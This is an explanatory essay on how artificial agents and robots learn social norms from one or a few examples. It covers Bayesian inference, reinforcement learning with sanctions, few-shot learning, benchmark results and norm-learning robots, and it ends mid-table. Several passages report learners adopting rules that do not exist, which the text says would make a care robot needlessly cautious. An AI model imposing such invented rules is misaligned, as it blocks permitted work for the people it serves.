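$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) \propto P(a \mid s, \nu)\,P_{\text{old}}(\nu), \qquad P(a \mid s, \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

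Better actions are more likely, but agents sometimes choose worse ones. The learner becomes suspicious when it sees someone pass up an easy gain.

In a simplified example, an agent stands beside an apple on a neighbour's land and can take it, for a reward of 1, or walk past, for a reward of 0. Without a rule, it walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. With a rule against taking the apple and a penalty of 1, the two options are equally good, so it walks past with probability 0.5. Seeing the agent walk past therefore multiplies a learner's odds that the rule exists by about 1.86.

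The learner complies with a rule once its belief reaches 0.95. Starting from 0.05, the odds have to rise by a factor of 361, from 1/19 to 19. Ten agents walking past ten apples would be enough, but nine would not. The canteen reprimand, with its factor of 50, would also fall short. With these settings, then, the learner is quick but not one-shot. A better prior could make it one-shot, since starting from 0.30 requires a factor of only about 44.

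Agents that are unsure of the norms can plan either by waiting for a probability of 0.95 or by sampling. To sample, an agent draws a random set of rules, including each rule with the probability it currently assigns to that rule. It obeys the set for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again, which lets it try out rules it is unsure of.

### What the agents learned

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. The experienced agents did not punish anyone, so the learner could learn only from their behaviour. Over 300 steps it accepted 83% of the norms on average. It learned one obligation poorly, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, and its belief in that norm reached only about 0.4. The farmer often failed to pay because it had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, and the learner took these failures as a sign that no such duty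 existed. A care worker would make the same mistake if she saw a colleague on crutches leave his tray and concluded that nobody had to return theirs.

The learner also accepted many rules that did not exist. By the end of the run, only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, and only 6% were real when the experienced agents followed just one norm. A rough calculation from these averages gives around 9 to 12 false rules per learner, regardless of how many real ones there were.

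Oldenburg and Tan found two causes. The first is that agents avoided some situations for reasons unrelated to any norm. Because the agents kept cleaning the river, it rarely became more than 55% dirty, and learners concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was that dirty.

The second cause is overlap between rules. A duty to clean the river at 30% dirt and a duty to clean it at 40% predict much the same behaviour. A careful learner would divide its belief between them, as the worker in the canteen divided hers between three scopes. But this learner updates each rule separately, because considering every combination of 68 rules would take far too long. Evidence for one rule therefore never lowers its belief in the others, so when a rule's scope is ambiguous, the learner may accept several versions at once. This is safe if the rules are easy to obey but would make a care robot needlessly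 cautious.

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Tan replaced agents as they died with newcomers who knew none of the norms. Six agents shared the world, and three of them were experienced at the start. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left passed to the newcomers even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations didn't last reliably even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the whole group eventually forgot them.

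There seem to be two reasons for this. First, every agent follows a prohibition, so a newcomer can learn it from all five of the others, but a new cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. Second, the agents in this experiment chose rules by sampling, so an agent that drew the cleaning duty might set off for the river, draw a different set of rules ten steps later and give up halfway. A learner that assumes everyone else knows the norms will take the abandoned trip as evidence against the duty, rather than as a sign that the other agent is uncertain.

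### Learning from punishment by trial and error

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually adjusts its behaviour towards whatever has brought more reward. A sanction counts as a loss of reward. The agent needs no explicit list of rules and does not calculate what a reprimand implies.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used this method to study food taboos in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. (This is not the Köster who studied infants.) Eight agents at a time collected berries worth four points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only one point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one had done the harm.

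In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it marked an agent with a different colour that only the other agents could see. Any agent could fire a beam at another, which took 35 points from the target. The shooter lost 20 points if the target was unmarked and gained 15 if it was marked.

Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that stopped eating the forbidden berry. In groups that punished more in the first 200 million steps of training, agents spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million (r = −0.79). Groups with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, did better still for part of the training because they had more practice at enforcement.

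The game marked offenders for these agents, so they never had to work out what counted as a breach before punishing it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) removed those markers. Every agent could see a public record of who had punished whom, and who had not punished when they could have. Each trained a classifier, a neural network that sorts cases into categories, to predict from a single image whether the group would disapprove of what another agent had been doing. Agents then received a small bonus for punishing when their classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when it did not.

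In one of their games, berries of a given colour grow faster when more of the field has that colour, so the 16 agents do best if they all plant the same colour. Half of them prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour, because they amplified whatever pattern of punishment had first arisen by chance. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, as nothing in the method favours good norms over bad ones.

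Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier partway through, after 50 to 100 million steps. When they let it continue in a second game, the group's reward rose early and then decayed. They aren't sure why. Once agents stopped doing the forbidden thing, the classifier may have received no more examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval.

### Does the Bayesian learner need less experience?

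Oldenburg and Tan claim that their method needs orders of magnitude less experience than learning from sanctions without a model of the world. The raw step counts support this. Their learner picked up most norms in 300 steps, while most of the learning in the berry-planting game took about 100 million steps, more than 300,000 times as many.

But the numbers come from separate papers with different games, and no one ran the two methods side by side. The learners also started with very different amounts of knowledge.

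| | Oldenburg and Tan | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner has at the start | A model of the game and 68 candidate rules | Raw images and a randomly initialised network | Raw images and a randomly initialised network |
| Who already has the norm | Three experienced agents | The game, which marks offenders | Nobody |
| Evidence about the norm | Other agents' actions | Rewards and punishments | A public record of punishments |
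| Experience | 300 steps | Hundreds of millions of steps | About 100 million steps |

The reinforcement learners spent part of their training learning to move, find food and aim. The agents in the planting game also had to create a norm before any of them could learn it. The Bayesian learner does far more computation per step, as Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge, because it has to work out a plan for every agent it observes.

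Starting with the list of 68 rules is a large advantage in itself. If each rule holds independently with probability 0.05, about 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough, on average, to identify the whole set. Watching three agents for 300 steps can easily supply that much information. The comparison shows the value of starting with a good model and a short list of possibilities, but it does not isolate the benefit of Bayes' rule. A fairer test would place both learners in the same established group after letting the reinforcement learner practise moving and foraging there.

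### When the true norm is not on the list

In these experiments, Oldenburg and Tan wrote the list of candidate norms, and it always included the ones that the experienced agents followed. They did not test what happens when the true norm is missing. Bayes' rule gives part of the answer. A norm that isn't on the list has in effect a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero whatever the learner observes.

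Suppose the canteen's real rule is that people must return trays during the lunch rush, when tables are scarce, but not at other times. The care worker considers only two possibilities, a rule that always applies and no rule at all. She sees five people return trays at noon, and her belief in the rule rises from 0.30 to 0.97. At three o'clock she sees two people leave theirs, and her belief falls to 0.18. It will keep swinging like this for as long as she works there, because neither of her hypotheses is right.

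A learner with two hypotheses could at least notice that something is wrong when what it sees is improbable under both. It could also reserve some of its prior for "a rule I haven't thought of". It would then know when to stop trusting its list and ask someone, although it still wouldn't know what the rule is.

Some missing rules would do little harm. The list has cleaning duties that start at 30% and 35% dirt, so a learner in a group that cleans at 33% would come close enough. The lack of a turn-taking rule is a bigger problem. Köster and colleagues mention an earlier study in which both artificial agents and human players solved a river-cleaning problem by taking turns, but none of the 68 candidate rules involves turns. A learner with that list would see each agent skip many cleanings, which looks like a breach of every cleaning duty it knows, and might well decide that nobody had to clean.

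Reinforcement learning partly shares this problem. The classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues used takes one image at a time, so it can learn a norm only if a breach leaves a visible trace. To help it, they had each agent change colour according to what it had last planted or cleaned. The classifier could not learn to classify cleaning out of turn as a breach unless the image showed whose turn it was.

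The obvious remedy is a longer list, which requires surprisingly little extra evidence. Suppose a designer makes the list a thousand times longer and spreads the prior evenly, so that each rule starts out a thousand times less probable. The learner then needs evidence a thousand times stronger, which in the canteen means only about eight more returns by different people. However, the learner also has to evaluate every candidate after every event, and a longer list contains more rules that agree about everything the learner has seen so far. For example, the worker can't learn whether the rule also applies at three by watching returns at noon, however many there are.

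Oldenburg and Tan suggest that an LLM could supply the prior. The LLM's list of possible rules would include ones about lunch rushes and taking turns. It might give a very low probability to a rule as odd as keeping one's arrows warm, but the learner would just take longer to learn that rule, as long as the probability isn't zero.

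## How machines learn from one example

Oldenburg and Tan gave their Bayesian learner a list of 68 possible rules, so it only had to work out which of them were in force. Most machine learning systems start without such a list. They get their expectations from earlier training and need a single example only for what remains to be learned. Researchers developed the main methods on handwriting, photographs and puzzles rather than on norms, but they could also be used to learn a norm from a frown or a demonstration.

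### Comparing examples in a learned space

A care robot might have one photograph of a properly cleared table and one of a table that staff would complain about, and have to classify a third. If it compared the photographs pixel by pixel, it would mostly be comparing the lighting, so it needs to compare the features that show whether a table is properly cleared.

Snell and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). A neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training adjusts the network until examples of the same class land close together and examples of different classes land far apart, as *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) explains. Each class k then gets a prototype, the average position of its labelled examples:

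$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\theta(x_i)$$

Here S_k is the set of labelled examples of class k, |S_k| is how many there are, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. To classify a new picture x, the method measures the distance d from its point to each prototype and turns the distances into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f_\theta(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(f_\theta(x),\,c_j)}}$$

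According to *Learning from Few Samples* (2020), Snell and colleagues mainly used the squared straight-line distance for d. With one example per class, there is nothing to average, so that example is the prototype, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes.

For example, suppose the network places the cleared table at (0, 0), the messy one at (4, 0) and the new one at (1, 0). The squared distances are 1 and 9, so the probability that the new table counts as cleared is

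$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-9}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-8}} \approx 0.9997$$

This confidence comes almost entirely from the network's earlier training. If the network had placed everything half as far apart, the squared distances would be 0.25 and 2.25 and the probability would be 0.88. The method also has to choose one of the classes it knows. A picture at (0, 50) resembles neither table but is slightly closer to the first, so the formula gives that class a probability of more than 0.999999.

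The network learns its features from many small practice tasks, called episodes. In each episode, the training program picks a few classes, gives the network one or a few labelled examples of each, and has it classify other examples of the same classes. The program then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the correct answers more probable. Training on many small tasks so that a new task needs few examples is called meta-learning.

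For norms, the learned space would largely determine which new acts a lesson applies to. Suppose a robot has one example of a forbidden act, leaving a tray in the canteen, and one of a permitted act, leaving a newspaper in the lounge. It then sees someone leave a mug in the lounge. If its network groups acts by object, the mug is close to the tray and the robot will classify the act as forbidden. If the network groups acts by room, the robot will classify it as permitted. Both groupings fit the two examples, so the robot cannot determine from them which is right.

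A prototype can come from a description instead of an example. Snell and colleagues report the best results at the time on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs that is a standard test of this method. In principle, a sentence such as "we don't leave crockery in the lounge" could therefore replace a demonstration.

### Starting weights that adapt in one step

Neural networks normally learn by making many small changes to their weights, so one example has little effect. Finn and colleagues looked for starting weights from which one or a few changes would be enough. They called the method model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, and described it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019) writes the change for one task as

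$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(T_i;\theta)$$

T_i is the new task, such as learning where one care home's queue forms. θ is the set of starting weights, and L measures how badly the model does on the task with those weights. The gradient ∇_θ L points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The step size α controls how far the weights move, and θ_i is the set of adapted weights.

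MAML then chooses the starting weights by how well the model does after this change, averaged over many training tasks:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T_i}\left[L(T_i;\theta_i)\right]$$

An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows why it matters that the error comes from the adapted weights. The model's output is a × b. The correct output is +1 in the half of care homes where people queue by the window, and −1 in the half where they queue by the wall. The error is the squared difference between the model's output and the correct output.

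Before the model sees any example, its best output is 0, which gives an error of 1 in every home. The weights (0, 0) and (0, 1) both produce this output. From (0, 0), a small change to either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from its first example. From (0, 1), with a step size of 0.5, one example moves a to +1 or −1 and the output is exactly right. Ordinary training on a mixture of homes does not favor either start, while MAML favors the second.

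Similarly, a good newcomer knows that the queue forms on one side and is ready to learn which side from the first person they see. However, starting weights that suit queues may not suit a different kind of rule. Each lesson also changes the model's weights, so whoever deploys it has to decide which changes to keep.

### Writing a program for one drawing

A person who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it again, and can also write it. Lake and colleagues tried to reproduce both abilities with a data set called Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes their system, which represents each character as a small program for drawing it. The program chooses some strokes, gives each one a shape and joins them together. The system learns from familiar alphabets which strokes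 and joins are common.

When the system is given a new character, it searches for a program that would probably have produced it. It can run the program again, with slight variations, to draw new examples. In the recognition test, it gets one new image and 20 different characters from the same alphabet, and has to pick the character that matches. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The system did at least as well as the people who took the test.

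Neural networks later improved at recognition, but often on versions of the test that researchers had made easier, according to *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019). The paper also found less progress on the other four tasks, which include drawing new examples. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that most published work mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. For a care worker, the equivalent would be distinguishing a rule about trays from one about television, which is easier than distinguishing a rule about trays at lunch from a rule about trays all day.

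The drawing programs also needed relatively little training data. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* reports that the system generalised very well even from Omniglot's smallest training set, because its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. The designers of a similar system for norms would need to specify what norms consist of. Oldenburg and Tan make a first attempt by giving each obligation a trigger, a goal and a deadline. A learner that represented norms this way could use them to predict other people's behaviour and to plan its own, much as a drawing program can both recognise a letter and write it.

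### Learning from the input alone

With in-context learning, the example is part of the LLM's input. If a user gives the model the line "cat, dog → dog, cat" and then "tea, milk →", it will probably continue with "milk, tea".

The LLM first splits the text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates them with information from earlier pieces, giving more weight to the pieces that seem relevant. The last layer turns the result into probabilities for the next piece of text. The line about cats and dogs therefore raises the probability of "milk", an effect that disappears if the user deletes the line.

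An LLM can learn from an example in its prompt without being trained on special episodes. Ordinary text contains lists, glossaries and worked exercises in which earlier lines help predict later ones, so training to predict text also rewards a model for using its context. In this respect, such training resembles meta-learning with the episodes already mixed into the text. Recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them state a possible rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails.

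This example is ambiguous, though. The rule could be to swap the two words or to put them in reverse alphabetical order, which would give "tea, milk". A model that answers "milk, tea" has relied on its training to choose the more common rule.

### What current systems achieve

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs the best-known tests of hidden-rule learning. Each puzzle in its ARC-AGI-2 test has a separate rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

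Machines have improved quickly at these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% a year earlier. Among commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, matching the previous top scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

People solved all of the puzzles, but only as a group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two to ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and that the foundation kept those that at least two of them had solved. An ordinary person working alone could score well below 100%, so the best systems may already be better than most people at this kind of few-shot learning.

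*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of turn-based games with no examples or instructions, in which a player has to explore to work out both the rules and the goal. This is closer to a newcomer's first day, but it is not one-shot learning, since players can learn from every move. ARC Prize also tested the games on people, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study with 458 participants.

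The table shows how leading models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) scored. In the foundation's Standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The December figures come from Faisal's news report.

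| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that the model described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. It was in effect writing small programs, as Lake and colleagues' system did for letters, but without being told what the parts of a game were.

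The gap between the two setups matters for norm learning because a model can work out a rule and then lose it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history, it scored 38.3%. The size of the gain is uncertain because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) implies a starting score of about 13% rather than 7.8%, so the two runs may have used different puzzles. A care robot that drew a conclusion from a headshake and discarded it within five minutes would look like a slow learner, even though its problem was memory.

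Robots have a harder version of the problem. In one-shot imitation, a robot sees a person or another robot do a task once and has to repeat it with the objects in different places. A common method trains a network on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network receives one demonstration and has to reproduce the actions in the other, so it can't succeed by copying the exact movements it saw.

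General-purpose models can now control some robots without being trained on the task. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The test measures how well a model controls a robot, not how well it learns from a demonstration. But a robot that already knows how to fold cloth needs a demonstration only to learn which fold a care home wants.

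### How much learning comes before the example

The phrase "one example" describes only the last step of the learning. By then, a prototypical network has trained on many episodes, MAML on many tasks, and Lake and colleagues' system on other alphabets. An LLM has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

People also bring a lot of earlier learning to a new example. The three-year-olds who objected to a puppet's behaviour had spent three years watching adults use objects, and by 11 months infants may already expect people to approve of conformity. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that people solved its puzzles with "no prior training", meaning that nobody had coached them for the test, but they had been looking at shapes and counting things since childhood. Evolution may have supplied some of this knowledge before birth, and that contribution is difficult to compare with any amount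 of training data.

LLMs are trained on far more language than young children hear. As an illustration, a child who hears 15,000 words a day has heard about 16 million by the age of three, while a model trained on 10 trillion words has had about 600,000 times as many. But the child has also seen and touched things, and people have reacted to what she did, while an LLM's training text mostly describes other people's experiences.

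A model can learn some hidden rules with far less training than an LLM gets. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That beat the previous year's winning competition score, although the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. The model still scored far below the best, so broad earlier training probably helps a great deal.

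The manager of a care home has little reason to hold a robot's earlier training against it, because developers train a model once and can then install it in thousands of homes. The manager mostly cares how many mistakes and resident complaints it takes to teach the robot a local rule. But earlier training matters for predicting where the robot will fail, because it may do well only on rules that resemble those in its training.

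Puzzle games provide some evidence of this. Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, and The Decoder summarises the results. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Anthropic also developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public.

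A model that already knows the rules of a game can score highly because of that useful prior knowledge, without learning anything from the example. Researchers could measure what the example adds by testing the model with and without it. Suppose a robot guesses the correct side for the snack queue in 50% of homes before it sees anyone queue and in 95% afterwards. The example has improved its accuracy by 45 percentage points. If it had started at 90%, the same final score would show a gain of only 5 points. Arbitrary norms are especially useful for this test because training gives a model little help in guessing them.

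### What the tests supply and a care home does not

Even a model that learns an arbitrary rule from one puzzle gets help that a newcomer to a group often lacks. In most of these tests, the model gets a marked example, a known question, a clear score and examples from a cooperative teacher.

An Omniglot test identifies the example image and the character it shows, but a care worker who sees a colleague frown has to work out what the frown was about. The care worker might have been reaching for the remote control, standing in front of the screen and talking over the news at the same time. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* notes that prototypical networks are hard to apply outside supervised learning (training on examples that each come with the right answer).

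A wrong label does the most damage when there is only one example, as when a newcomer learns from a single event, because no other examples dilute the mistake. Suppose the robot in the earlier calculation mistakes a messy table at (4, 0) for a cleared one and uses it as its only example of a cleared table. Both prototypes are then at the same point, so the robot gives every new table a probability of 0.5. If it had five examples of cleared tables and only one was wrong, the prototype would move from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0), and the table at (1, 0) would still count as cleared with a probability above 0.999.

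The tests also make clear what the learner has to find. A system taking the Omniglot test is given 20 characters, one of which is the right answer, and an ARC-AGI-2 solver is given pairs of grids connected by a rule. ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal, but players still know that the game has one. Most minutes in a care home, however, contain no lesson about norms. A robot that looked for one in every minute would learn many rules that don't exist, as Oldenburg and Tan's agents did.

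A puzzle solver's success is also easy to judge. The submitted grid is either right or wrong, and an ARC-AGI-3 player who finds the goal moves on to the next level. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself stresses that such closed, predictable games do not capture the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation has the same result in a game, but in a care home one resident may complain about a tray on Monday and a different one may ignore it on Tuesday. A worker who gets no complaints for a month may have learned the rule, or her colleagues may be too polite to correct her. Exploration is also riskier in a care home, because a wrong move can upset a resident rather than just waste a turn.

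Puzzle designers choose examples that reveal the rule, and ARC-AGI-2 excludes puzzles that people in testing could not solve from the examples provided. A colleague who clears his tray at noon isn't trying to teach anyone, so his example may leave unclear how widely the rule applies. A newcomer usually gets an example chosen for her benefit only when someone stops to tell her the rule or correct her mistake.

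## Learning a norm from one instruction or correction

A newcomer who is told a rule, or told what they did wrong, doesn't have to guess why someone frowned, but still has to decide how broadly the instruction or correction applies. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this who owns the mug and that it must leave the mug alone. Because the correction includes a reason, the robot can also apply the lesson to Casey's other belongings.

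### A robot that learns who owns what

Tan and colleagues built a system that can extract all of this from one remark, and ran it on a two-armed robot called Baxter. The system stores a graph that links objects to people. Each link carries the probability that the person owns the object, and the probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1 because people share things. A separate list records what people have forbidden or allowed the robot to do with particular objects. General norms take the form of short logical rules, such as

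`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

which means that the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. The part after "if" is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of an object. Other predicates describe an object's colour or location. The robot may do anything that it has no rule or instruction against.

Because ownership is uncertain, a rule applies with some probability. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, and knows of no other possible owner, the rule forbids throwing the wallet away with probability 0.75. A user decides how high this probability must be before the robot obeys the rule. At a threshold of 0.5 the robot keeps the wallet, and at 0.9 it throws it away.

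When someone states a rule, the robot can adopt it immediately, but it first checks the rule against what people have already allowed, because speakers leave out details that the context supplies. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but it hardly ever means "don't touch anyone's stuff". The robot may therefore narrow a stated rule, but it does not widen it. Suppose Blake has let the robot move a cup in the kitchen and later says, "Don't touch my things." The robot looks for a condition that would still allow it to move the cup, and might conclude that the ban covers only the things on Blake's desk. One event cannot settle a norm's scope, so the robot uses this assumption about speakers as a prior.

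People also forbid things without giving a reason. If the robot hears "Don't throw this wallet away", it adds the wallet to its list and looks for a rule that explains the ban. It starts with a ban on throwing anything away, then adds conditions so that the rule doesn't cover objects people have let it throw away. If someone later allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot adds an exception to the rule. With one forbidden wallet and nothing allowed so far, a ban on throwing anything away fits as well as a ban on throwing away people's property, so the robot needs more cases. In one demonstration, a user forbade the robot to pick up three owned objects and let it pick up an unowned one. The robot then refused to pick up another owned object.

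A robot that already knows the rule can reason in the other direction and infer an owner from a ban. Suppose it gives Alexis a 0.30 chance of owning an object and Blake a 0.50 chance, independently of each other, and its only rule forbids throwing away owned things. The probability that the rule covers this object is 1 − 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65. Someone then stops the robot from throwing the object away. By Bayes' rule,

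$$P(\text{Alexis owns it} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{1 \times 0.30}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

and the probability for Blake rises to 0.77. If the object were red and another rule forbade throwing away red things, the robot would have expected the ban anyway and would learn nothing about the owner.

When a person unexpectedly forbids an action, the robot may be wrong about who owns the object or about the rules. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to decide which to revise. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about owners. They would have preferred to infer owners and rules together, but saw no principled way to choose a prior over rules.

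### How well the robot learned

The main tests took place in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. It had to infer these rules after being told only which actions were allowed on some of the blocks.

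When the robot had this information for every block and knew all the owners, its rules classified 99.5% of actions correctly. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with information on half of the blocks and to 78.7% with a quarter. (The paper's text gives the middle condition as three quarters, but its table gives it as half.) Uncertainty about owners reduced these figures to 88.9%, 84.2% and 76.1%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

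In another test, the robot had to either throw away or collect all 20 blocks except where a norm forbade it, and it received a correction after every mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes in each task. Without learning, it would have made 15 when throwing blocks away and 8.75 when collecting them. Each task involved two of the rules, so the robot needed roughly three corrections per rule.

Tan and colleagues show learning from a single remark only in a video demonstration. A user asks the robot Baxter to clear a table and says "No Baxter, that's mine!" when it tries to throw away a red object. Baxter infers that the other red objects also belong to this user and leaves them alone. When a second person asks it to throw away one of the first user's objects, it refuses. The second person then claims to be the object's only owner, and Baxter throws it away. A care robot that accepted such claims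 would throw away a resident's photographs if someone else claimed to own them.

### When teachers disagree

A learner can handle conflicting instructions by recording how much evidence supports a norm and how much opposes it. Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, represents both amounts with a belief interval. The lower end is the share of evidence that supports the norm, and the upper end is 1 minus the share that opposes it. The gap between them is the share of evidence that neither supports nor opposes the norm.

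Suppose the new care worker wonders whether staff are forbidden to eat in the lounge. Before she asks, her interval for "forbidden" is [0, 1]. A colleague says they are. If she assigns 0.9 of her belief to that answer and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, the interval becomes [0.90, 1]. Another colleague, whom she trusts equally, then says eating there is fine. The method multiplies the shares and discards combinations that contradict each other, which account for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for "forbidden", 0.09 for "allowed" and 0.01 uncommitted. Dividing each by their total of 0.19 gives "forbidden" an interval of [0.47, 0.53].

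A single probability could be 0.5 both before she asked anyone and after her colleagues disagreed. The intervals distinguish the two situations, which is useful because at first she can ask anybody, but after the disagreement she should ask someone with authority.

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, use these intervals in a system that learns from English sentences. It extracts the behaviour, the place if the sentence names one, and either how acceptable or how common the behaviour is. It can therefore learn from both "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" without contradiction. Each sentence gets a weight of 0.9, and the system accepts a norm once the midpoint of the interval reaches 0.9. A single unopposed sentence gives a midpoint of 0.95, which is enough for the system to learn a norm in one shot.

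The fixed weight is a weakness. In one of the paper's examples, a bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say they should not, a stranger says they should, and a sign says they can. The system gives about 0.48 each to "optional" and "impermissible" because it gives the driver's statement no more weight than the stranger's.

Olson and Forbus gave the system 100 sentences that stated norms, mixed with 135 that did not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The system found a norm in all 100 of the former and in only four of the latter. It then answered all 94 test questions correctly. The questions concerned behaviours and places from the lessons, so they tested whether the system had understood and stored the norms, but not whether it could apply them to new cases.

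A learner can also attach a norm to the wrong place. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, surveyed people about what is permitted in a library and a boardroom. Everyone accepted talking in the boardroom, but only 42% accepted it in the library. Two simulated learners received these judgments as they moved from the library to the boardroom. One always had accurate information about its location, and its final interval for talking in the library was [0.27, 0.64]. The other had uncertain location information near the door and counted some boardroom evidence towards the library. Its interval was narrower, at [0.57, 0.78], but did not contain the true figure of 0.42.

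### Learning constraints from demonstrations

If no teacher can state the rules, a robot might learn them by watching people who follow them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) tries this in a simulated supermarket, where the learner observes norm-abiding shoppers before attempting the task. If it sees a shopper take an action in some position, it treats that action as obligatory there. If another shopper does something different in the same position, it treats both actions as permitted, and it treats everything else as forbidden.

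After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a shopping basket, the learner had an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions it could occupy, so it had little left to learn by trial and error. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of its own practice, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. It also broke no norms while learning. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could break norms more than 50 times per attempt early in training.

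Scheutz and Little acknowledge that most of these "obligations" are only efficient steps towards the basket. After a single demonstration, the learner would treat the demonstrator's entire route as compulsory, an extreme form of over-imitation. The instruction "Pay before you leave" conveys the norm without the route.

A second algorithm comes closer to this by comparing what changes at the locations different shoppers have in common. From two complete trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Both methods assume that actions always have the expected result. If someone bumped the robot into a position where it had never observed a shopper, it would have no basis for choosing its next action.

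### Three readings of one correction

An instruction can leave a norm's scope unclear even when it seems to state it. Suppose the care home's manager uses an LLM agent to write to clients. The agent drafts a letter to Margaret Lind, who pays for her father's place, and begins it "Dear Margaret". The manager says, "Don't use first names with this client." The agent could take this to cover only letters to Mrs Lind, every form of address to her, or all use of first names.

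| Later task | Narrow reading | Intended reading | Excessive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
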